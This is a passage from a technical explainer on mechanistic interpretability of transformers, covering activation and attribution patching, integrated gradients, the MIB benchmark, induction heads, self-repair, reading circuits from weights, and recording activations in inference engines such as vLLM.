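Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the first "John". Recorded attention patterns suggested what each group of heads was doing. They took the contrasting sentences from the same three-name set they used for mean ablation.

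| Group | Heads | Path patch that located it | Recorded attention | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | To the logits | "to" → "Mary" | Output weights copy names |
| Negative name movers | 2 | To the logits | "to" → "Mary" | Output weights copy names with the sign reversed |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | To the name movers' queries | "to" → second "John" | Patching all four shifts the name movers' attention towards "John" |
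| Duplicate token heads | 3 | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Second "John" → first "John" | Patching position information; random text |
| Induction heads | 4 | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Second "John" → the token after the first "John" | Patching position information; repeated random text |
| Previous token heads | 2 | To the induction heads' keys | Each token → the one before it | Random text |
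| Backup name movers | 8 | To the logits, after ablating the name movers | Varied | Attention and output compared with the name movers' |

The evidence for the name movers is the most complete. Their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers also passed name vectors through each head's output-value matrices, as if the head had attended to nothing else. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

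The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the repeated subject, "John") needed a more elaborate test, because their output could tell the name movers to avoid either the word "John" or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched these heads' outputs from sentences that altered one kind of information at a time:

| Information in the patched outputs | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Both original | 3.55 |
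| Original position, random name | 2.45 |
| Original position, names exchanged | 1.77 |
| Positions exchanged, original name | −0.99 |
| Both exchanged | −3.16 |

The repeated name and its position both matter, but position matters more. When both were exchanged, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position information came from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching those heads with activations from sentences with altered positions lowered the log-odds at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

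The evidence for some other groups of heads is weaker. Wang and colleagues did not check the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads to confirm how they work. They also chose the backup heads using an arbitrary 2% cut-off, and only four of the eight behaved much like name movers.

The circuit also led to a test that needs no internal access. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again cut the log-odds from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, this error rate was 0.4%. The researchers accept that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so the result only modestly supports the claims about individual heads.

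### Choosing the contrast and the output measure

The John and Mary study corrupted its prompts by swapping names. Other early work added random noise to the embeddings of the important words. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods could lead to different conclusions.

When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16. An influential account of where models process facts relied on that kind of peak. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the landmark with another one instead of adding noise, the peak mostly disappeared. Across their settings, the highest effect under noise was two to five times the highest effect under replacement. But replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

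On the John and Mary task, noise made L0H10, one of the duplicate token heads, appear to hurt performance, although the earlier experiments showed that it helps. This is probably because noise puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text. L0H10 is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely vanished.

The choice of output measure also affects which heads a test detects. If the contrasting prompt gives "Mary" a probability of 1%, restoring a head that pushes against "Mary" can lower that probability by at most one percentage point, which is easy to miss, but it can still lower the log-odds by a large amount. With replaced names, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers using log-odds but only one using probability. They recommend log-odds and replacements that keep the prompt realistic.

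Even with those choices, patching whole heads one at a time detected only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had used path patching and manual inspection, which found much that a simple sweep would have missed.

### Estimating every patch with one backward pass

Activation patching takes one run per component. Patching every head in GPT-2 small on the 15-token prompt takes 144 runs, and patching each neuron at each position separately takes 552,960. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At ten runs a second, patching them all would take more than eight years for a single pair of prompts.

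Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It assumes that the log-odds change in a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other:

$$m\big(x \mid v \leftarrow v(x')\big) - m(x) \;\approx\; \big(v(x') - v(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}$$

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the original prompt and 2.0 on the contrasting one, and its gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.3. The method takes two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute every gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) showed that the same formula works for edges.

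Attribution patching also needs no write access, so a researcher could use it with software that exposes activations and gradients but doesn't allow changes. Checking its estimates does require write access. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank the components, then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

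### When the estimate fails

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from the gradient at the starting point, so it can be inaccurate when the gradient changes along the way. Suppose a head scores "Mary" 8 points above the only other token, which gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.9997. A patch that lowers the score by 10 reduces the weight to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the softmax at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so the estimated change is −0.003. Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys whose effects attribution patching missed for this reason. They fix the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

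Kramár and colleagues also found errors when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 1.0 to the log-odds directly but subtracts 0.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect effect by a quarter makes the estimated total zero. To find such components, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute estimates.

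Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. It replaces the single gradient with an average over $K$ points between the two values:

$$\big(v(x') - v(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v \,=\, v(x) + \alpha_k (v(x') - v(x))}$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the softmax example, ten points give −0.884, very close to the true −0.880. The calculation does need write access, because the researcher has to set the activation to each intermediate value. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten points as well, but starts from zero instead of a second prompt.

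The cost depends on what the researcher varies. Moving the input embeddings from one prompt to the other takes one pass per point for the whole model. Moving one layer's activations at a time multiplies that by the number of layers, and moving each head separately multiplies it by the number of heads. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads and one pair of prompts, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the researcher reads | What the researcher overwrites | Approximate cost |
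|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Head outputs from one prompt | Head outputs on the other | 2 recorded runs, then 144 |
| Path patching to one receiver | Head outputs from both prompts | Head outputs, then the receiver | 2 recorded runs, then up to 288 |
| Attribution patching | Head outputs from both prompts, and gradients | Nothing | 2 forward passes and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | The same | Embeddings or head outputs | 5 to 720 forward and backward passes |

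Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a share of the full range of effects. For attribution patching, the errors ranged from 7% to 69%. Integrated gradients with ten points cut the error from 18% to 3% on the John and Mary task in GPT-2, but only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. Integrated gradients becomes exact with enough points, so ten may have been too few for factual recall.

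These errors can change which heads end up in a circuit. In GPT-2, L4H11, one of the two previous-token heads, ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

Integrated gradients for each head becomes expensive in larger models. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters. They propose adding the next term of the expansion:

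$$\text{effect} \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. A second backward pass is enough to compute this term without building $H$. The correction lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, the change in activation was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error, though splitting the change into five steps fixed this.

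Another approach is to use a few exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons in Gemma-2-9B and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

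Researchers still need to check the estimates on each new kind of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with real patches in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation (r = 0.089). Changes to direction words had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but their real effect was negative.

### What the MIB benchmark found

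Accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a good circuit, because a circuit test changes many components together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that scores the resulting circuits. For each method, they take circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, replace everything outside each circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measure faithfulness. One of their scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is ideal. On the John and Mary task:

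| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Information flow routes is the only method here, apart from random choice, that uses neither a contrasting prompt nor gradients. It keeps a connection if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. It beat random choice in most of the benchmark's tests but did far worse than the methods that estimate causal effects.

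The poor result for exact patching on Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they used fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. Attribution patching also treats connections separately, so the second reason can't fully explain the gap. Overall, integrated gradients on the inputs did best.

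Methods score better on the benchmark when their contrasts match the one it tests. On GPT-2 small, where lower is better, attribution patching scored 0.03 with contrasting prompts and 0.29 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, which means a low score shows that a circuit explains one particular contrast well.

A shared task later that year invited other teams to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several methods. Another team removed connections that helped on one sample of prompts but hurt on another. Its full method, which also changed how it selected connections, matched or beat the best earlier scores on several tasks. But it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against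 0.09, where lower is better.

### Induction heads and the limits of testing

The 2022 study of induction heads shows how the strength of a claim depends on which interventions researchers were able to run. Olsson and colleagues asked whether these heads, which continue repeated sequences, account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They measured that ability by how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They graded their evidence as follows:

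| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came mainly from ablating heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the ability. Models with MLPs are harder to interpret, because the ability might also come from interactions between MLPs and attention.

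Olsson and colleagues ran these ablations only on their small models because the ablations took more computing than any other measurement in the study. They also had full access to their large models, the biggest of which had 13 billion parameters, but their evidence there was mostly that two changes happened at the same time. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, induction heads formed and the context score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. They point out that something else might have caused both changes, such as the models learning to combine layers in general, which would help other mechanisms as well as induction heads.

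They also intervened on the architecture. An induction head normally relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't form one. The researchers trained new models in which each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. One-layer models then gained the ability to learn from context, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. This is good evidence that the mechanism is enough to produce the ability, but it doesn't show that large models rely on nothing else.

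Even the causal results depend on how the researchers ran the ablation. They set a head's output to zero but held all later attention patterns at their recorded values. This measures the head's contribution to later values and to the logits, but not its effect on where later heads attend. A previous token head, which works by changing an induction head's keys, could therefore look unimportant in this test.

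### Self-repair

Researchers can also freeze later activations to measure self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Self-repair is why ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small barely changed the log-odds. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the model. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

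To measure self-repair, a researcher ablates the component twice, once with later components frozen at their original outputs and once with everything recomputed:

$$\text{self-repair} = m_{\text{recomputed}} - m_{\text{frozen}}$$

Suppose the log-odds are 3.5 normally. Ablating the head lowers them to 1.5 if later components are frozen, but only to 3.1 if later components can respond. The head directly contributes 2.0, and later components make up 1.6 of that, or 80%, when it is ablated. Someone who ran only the ablation without freezing would see a drop of 0.4 and might leave the head out of the circuit.

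*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made a similar comparison for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. To avoid measuring noise, it examined, for each head, the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits.

Self-repair isn't always a matter of spare heads taking over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the name movers and measured each later component's contribution to the log-odds before and after, $x_c$ and $y_c$. A component's share of the repair is

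$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39%. They suppressed the right name less once the name movers were removed. Wang and colleagues had found that L10H7 even started to promote the right name.

A weakness of frozen runs is that they combine activations that would not normally occur together, since later heads keep the outputs they had before the ablation. A frozen run can measure a head's direct contribution, but the later activations must be recomputed to show what the model would do without that head.

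A researcher can avoid triggering self-repair by tracing connections without changing anything. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) did this in GPT-2 small and needed no contrasting prompt. They used the same kind of query-key directions that Franco and colleagues later used. But they still had to test the connections' effect on the model's answers to show that the connections mattered for the John and Mary task.

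## What model weights add to recorded activations

In circuit analysis, model weights let a researcher regenerate activations that nobody saved and work out how a component would act on inputs that nobody has run.

### What can be recomputed from what

| What the researcher has | What they can compute | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and input tokens | Every activation, and every gradient for a chosen output measure | Nothing |
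| Weights and the residual stream entering a layer, at every position | Everything in that layer and all later ones, including the logits | Activations in earlier layers |
| Weights and one MLP's hidden activations | That MLP's output, neuron by neuron | The rest of the run |
| Weights alone | Fixed connections, such as how a token would affect the logits through a given head | Which connections matter on real text |
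| Recordings alone | Attention patterns from queries and keys; a sublayer's output from the stream before and after it | Almost everything else, unless someone recorded it |

The second row requires every position because attention heads read from earlier tokens. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that keys and values recomputed from saved residual vectors matched the originals bit for bit. On Gemma 3 4B, one residual vector per token takes up 5 KB, compared with 136 KB for the keys and values of every layer. Someone with the weights can therefore store only the residual vectors and recompute the keys and values later.

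### Inputs that nobody has run

If a researcher records an attention head on a thousand prompts that never mention Zagreb, the recordings don't directly show what the head would do with that word. With the weights, the researcher can apply the head's output-value matrices to any vector, including the embedding of "Zagreb". Enough varied recordings of a purely linear step would let the researcher solve for its matrix, but that amounts to recovering the weights. For a nonlinear step such as an MLP, a finite set of recordings can't determine the output for every other input.

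Dunefsky and colleagues used weights in this way to interpret transcoder features. They took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding, which gives each token's direct effect on the feature. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

They then tried to explain features without reading any of the text that activated them. For one feature in layer 8, they used activations to find which earlier features contributed to it on a hidden prompt, and weights to find what those earlier features respond to. This pointed to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and then a semicolon, so they guessed that the layer 8 feature responds to semicolons inside citations. When they looked at the text, the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

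Weights can also help narrow down which heads to test. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes a number from each head's weights that reflects how strongly the head depends on rotary position embeddings. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower values tended to behave more like induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. But a low value doesn't guarantee that a head is an induction head, so the candidates still need testing on real inputs.

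### Token-to-token tables

The clearest early example of reading circuits from weights is the 2021 analysis by Elhage and colleagues of small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. Ignoring normalisation, constants and position, the logits of a one-layer model are

$$u_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \left(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $W_E$ has one column per token. The first product, $W_U W_E$, is a table of how each token directly affects the prediction of the next one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The product in brackets is a similar table for each head, showing how attending to a given earlier token affects the prediction of every possible next token. Another table, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the head's attention score for every pair of tokens.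 With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Reading the tables together gives three-token patterns, each made up of an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token. For example, a head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". One table links "keep" to the current token and the other links "keep" to the next token, so nothing in the head connects "in" specifically with "mind". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind by reading the weights.

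The tables alone can't predict a head's effect in a given prompt, because the softmax makes tokens compete for attention. For example, a head might promote nouns related to the news, but give Python keywords much higher attention scores and write almost nothing when it attends to them. It would then have almost no effect in a Python file, even though its table entries for the nouns are unchanged. To predict the head's effect, a researcher also needs to know which other tokens are likely to appear in the prompt.

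### How heads combine across layers

In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can affect a second-layer head through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-, K- or V-composition. They estimate its strength from the weights, which for keys means computing

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $h_1$ is the earlier head, $h_2$ is the later one, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The measure is high when the later head's keys read from the directions that the earlier head writes to. For queries, the calculation uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and for values it uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ instead. The researchers then subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

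"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" examined a model in which the only clear connections between heads were K-composition between a previous token head in the first layer and several induction heads in the second. The weights also showed signs of the matching and copying that induction heads need. As a check, the paper ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the second-layer heads attended where induction heads should.

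"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" later reported a bug in the code behind its composition diagram. The corrected diagram still showed the induction heads' connection to the previous token head, but it also showed more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The repeated-token test couldn't have revealed this mistake, because both versions of the circuit predict the same behaviour.

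### Modular addition

Researchers have come closest to a complete account of a transformer with an MLP by studying a model trained on a much narrower task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The model has a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs and learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

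The model treats numbers as angles on a circle. For each of several frequencies $k$, let $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $\omega_k a$ and $\omega_k b$.
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For the cosine, the identity is $\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$.
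3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$u_c \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. For 50 + 80, the sum is 130 and the right answer is 17. When $c$ is 17, every angle is a whole number of turns, so all five cosines are 1. With equal strengths, they add up to 5. For $c$ = 18, they add up to about −2.0. Using several frequencies separates the right answer from its neighbours.

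The researchers first multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get a single map from neurons to logits. This is reasonable here because the path that bypasses the MLP matters little. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, made up almost all of the map. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the map's norm.

Those weights show how the output depends on the MLP's activations, but not whether the MLP computes the right quantities. To check that, Nanda and colleagues needed the activations. They projected the neurons' activations onto the ten directions and found that the sines and cosines of the summed angles explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula involving one frequency.

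Ablations then tested whether the model depends on this computation. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the prediction error, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Removing only those ten directions raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. This is much stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score alone, because the proposed formula explains the weights, the activations and the effects of removing parts.

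This was possible because the model is small and performs only one task. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could run every one. It also has a single MLP, so there is no later nonlinearity between the MLP's neurons and the logits. The analysis still took a lot of manual work.

A weight matrix may look disordered just because it is in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied modular multiplication, where earlier analyses had found a dense and apparently uninterpretable mixture of frequencies. Basing the frequencies on multiplication instead of addition made the analysis much simpler. The model had learned a version of multiplying by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

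Other networks may not use the same algorithm for addition either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

### Why weights are harder to read in large models

In larger models, researchers can't multiply weight matrices all the way from input to output, because the nonlinearity in each MLP makes each neuron's contribution depend on the input. Leaving out the MLPs would mean ignoring about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

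Transcoders partly solve this problem, because their features have fixed connections. For a cross-layer transcoder, the fixed part of the edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$V_{s\to t} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}$$

where $d_s^\ell$ and $e_t$ are again the decoder and encoder vectors. Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. It leaves out routes through attention heads, whose strength depends on the attention pattern.

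Many large virtual weights appear to be by-products of superposition. Three unit vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they are spread out evenly, each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so reading one also picks up some of the other two. The same happens when millions of features share a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues call the unwanted connections interference. In their 18-layer model, many of the strongest virtual weights on a "say a game name" feature had no clear link to games.

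A large weight between two features has no effect if they are never active together, so the researchers adjusted each weight using recorded activations:

$$V^{\text{adjusted}}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\; V_{s\to t}$$

where $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the two features' activations, averaged over a large body of text. A virtual weight of 4 between features that are never active together becomes 0. If the fraction is 10, a weight of 0.2 becomes 2. The adjusted connections for the game feature made more sense, but the method can also make tiny weights look important, and it handles inhibition poorly. It also means that even a description meant to hold for all prompts depends on recordings from a particular set of them.

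Filtering weights by size doesn't reliably separate useful ones from interfering ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) represented 128 features in 16 dimensions and found that the two kinds of weights overlapped in size. They suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits across all inputs. Removing each connection and measuring the effect on the model's predictions would separate useful weights from interfering ones more reliably, but 10 million features have about 100 trillion ordered pairs to test.

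Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear example of an interference weight in a one-layer model trained on text. When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh this effect, so the model can still predict the final "E". The weight connects an input token directly to an output token, so the interference can't come from a badly chosen feature.

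Some large weights are useful. In the same model, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promoted Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But useful and harmful weights appeared at every size, so a researcher can't tell them apart by size alone.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether removing interference would leave a model simple enough to read. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 but still left about 100 million. Nearly half of a random sample of the original virtual weights helped the model's predictions on average. Removing interference therefore isn't enough by itself, and the researchers think a better choice of units would help more.

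### Adding two-digit numbers

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the inputs. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. Most virtual weights between these features made sense, probably because removing features unrelated to addition also removed much of the interference.

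The connections showed a general version of the two-path mechanism that the team had found for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features detect one of the numbers being added. These feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and then promote sums ending in 5.

There is a mathematical reason for the middle step. Before its nonlinearity, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form $g(a) + h(b)$, so

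$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

Suppose a feature activates when its input is above zero, and each number in an addition problem contributes separately to that input. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two problems have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, because they combine the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and couldn't represent "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step, and this argument holds for every prompt.

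As with modular addition, the researchers could run every input in the domain. They still needed recorded activations to choose the features, and their results don't show what those features do outside arithmetic.

### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* forces most weights to zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. This makes the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable, and the method was hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a language model to propose when each remaining weight should matter, then tests those proposals on new data. Ordinary dense models have no comparable set of readable units for their weights.

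Circuits from weight-sparse models need causal tests too. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which these circuits were small and easy to interpret but could still misrepresent how the model computed its answers.

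## Open models whose software does not expose their activations

Anyone with a model's weights and the input tokens can recompute every activation, but recording the activations requires software that keeps each value long enough to copy it. Much of the software that runs open models does not keep them that long. Inference engines such as vLLM are designed to generate text quickly for many users at once, and they gain speed by never storing some intermediate values and overwriting others almost immediately.

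### Attention patterns that never reach memory

Most engines compute attention with a fused kernel, a single program on the graphics processor (GPU) that combines steps older code ran separately. FlashAttention is the best-known example. For each position $i$, it works through the earlier positions in blocks, and for each block $B$ it updates two running totals:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_{ij}}, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j$$

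Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $v_j$ is the value vector. After the last block, the head's mixture of values is $y_i / \ell_i$. (Real kernels also rescale the totals to avoid very large numbers.) The attention weight $A_{ij}$ would be $e^{s_{ij}}/\ell_i$, but $\ell_i$ is complete only after the last block, and by then the kernel has discarded the individual scores.

A recording step placed around the kernel can't recover the attention pattern, because the full pattern never exists in the GPU's main memory. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, list what they could capture from a small model on vLLM. Attention scores and patterns were the only items they couldn't get without changing the kernel.

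The queries and keys are still available, so a researcher can recompute any part of the attention pattern afterwards. The researcher can also freeze the patterns for a gradient calculation by blocking the gradient through the queries and keys. But replacing a pattern with one from another prompt requires attention code that stores the patterns.

### Hooks that never run

Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen module, such as an MLP, finishes running. An ordinary hook can access only the module's inputs and outputs, so values computed in between may be inaccessible.

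Engines also avoid running Python by compiling the model, which merges neighbouring operations, and recording the resulting GPU operations as a "CUDA graph" that they can replay for each new token. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, notes that this replay bypasses Python hooks. According to PyTorch, the library in which most of these models are written, adding or removing a hook after compilation also has no effect by default. A recording script can therefore run without an error and capture nothing new. *PreFT* (2026) warns that careless changes to vLLM's compiled layers either break the compilation or give stale results.

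Researchers can switch these optimisations off and accept slower generation, or they can build the recording step into the compiled program. Building it in can slightly change the model's output. When Yu and colleagues captured queries and keys at 16-bit precision, the compiler had to write out values that it would otherwise have kept at higher precision, and the results shifted slightly. The results did not shift when they used 32-bit precision.

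### Two vectors in place of the residual stream

In vLLM's code for Llama-type models, a layer doesn't add its MLP output to the residual stream. It leaves the addition to the next layer's normalisation kernel, which can do both jobs in one step. Each layer therefore returns two vectors, $h$ and $r$, and the residual stream is their sum:

$$x = h + r$$

Khatri explains that $h$ is the MLP output and $r$ is the residual stream before that output is added. Both have the same width as the stream, so a script that keeps only $h$ gets a vector with the right shape but the wrong values. The same script works on GPT-2, because vLLM returns a single vector for that model. The next kernel also overwrites both vectors, so the researcher has to copy them immediately.

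### Activations split across processors

A model too large for one GPU has to run on several. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix. vLLM's *Supported Models* gives an example plan, which splits the matrices that produce keys, values and neuron activations by column, and the output matrices of attention and the MLP by row. On four GPUs, each one would compute 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The MLP output is then a sum over GPUs:

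$$m = \sum_{g=1}^{4} W_{\text{out}}^{(g)}\, a^{(g)}$$

Before the GPUs combine their results, each has a vector with all 4,096 entries, but it is only one part of this sum, so a recording made then would again have the right shape but the wrong values. Afterwards, every GPU holds the same complete vector, so recording on one of them is enough. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording the residual stream at this point in Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

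Engines also merge tokens from many users' requests into one long list and cut long prompts into chunks. Row 500 of a recorded tensor might therefore be the 12th token of one prompt at one step and the 3,000th token of another prompt at the next. At every step, Khatri's software uses the engine's scheduling data to match each row to its prompt and token position.

### The size of a complete recording

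Even with working hooks, there may be too much to save. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 14,336 neurons per MLP. At two bytes per number, a prompt of $N$ tokens takes up:

| Quantity | Bytes | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention patterns | 32 × 32 × N² × 2 | 137 GB | 35 TB |
| MLP hidden activations | 32 × 14,336 × N × 2 | 7.5 GB | 120 GB |
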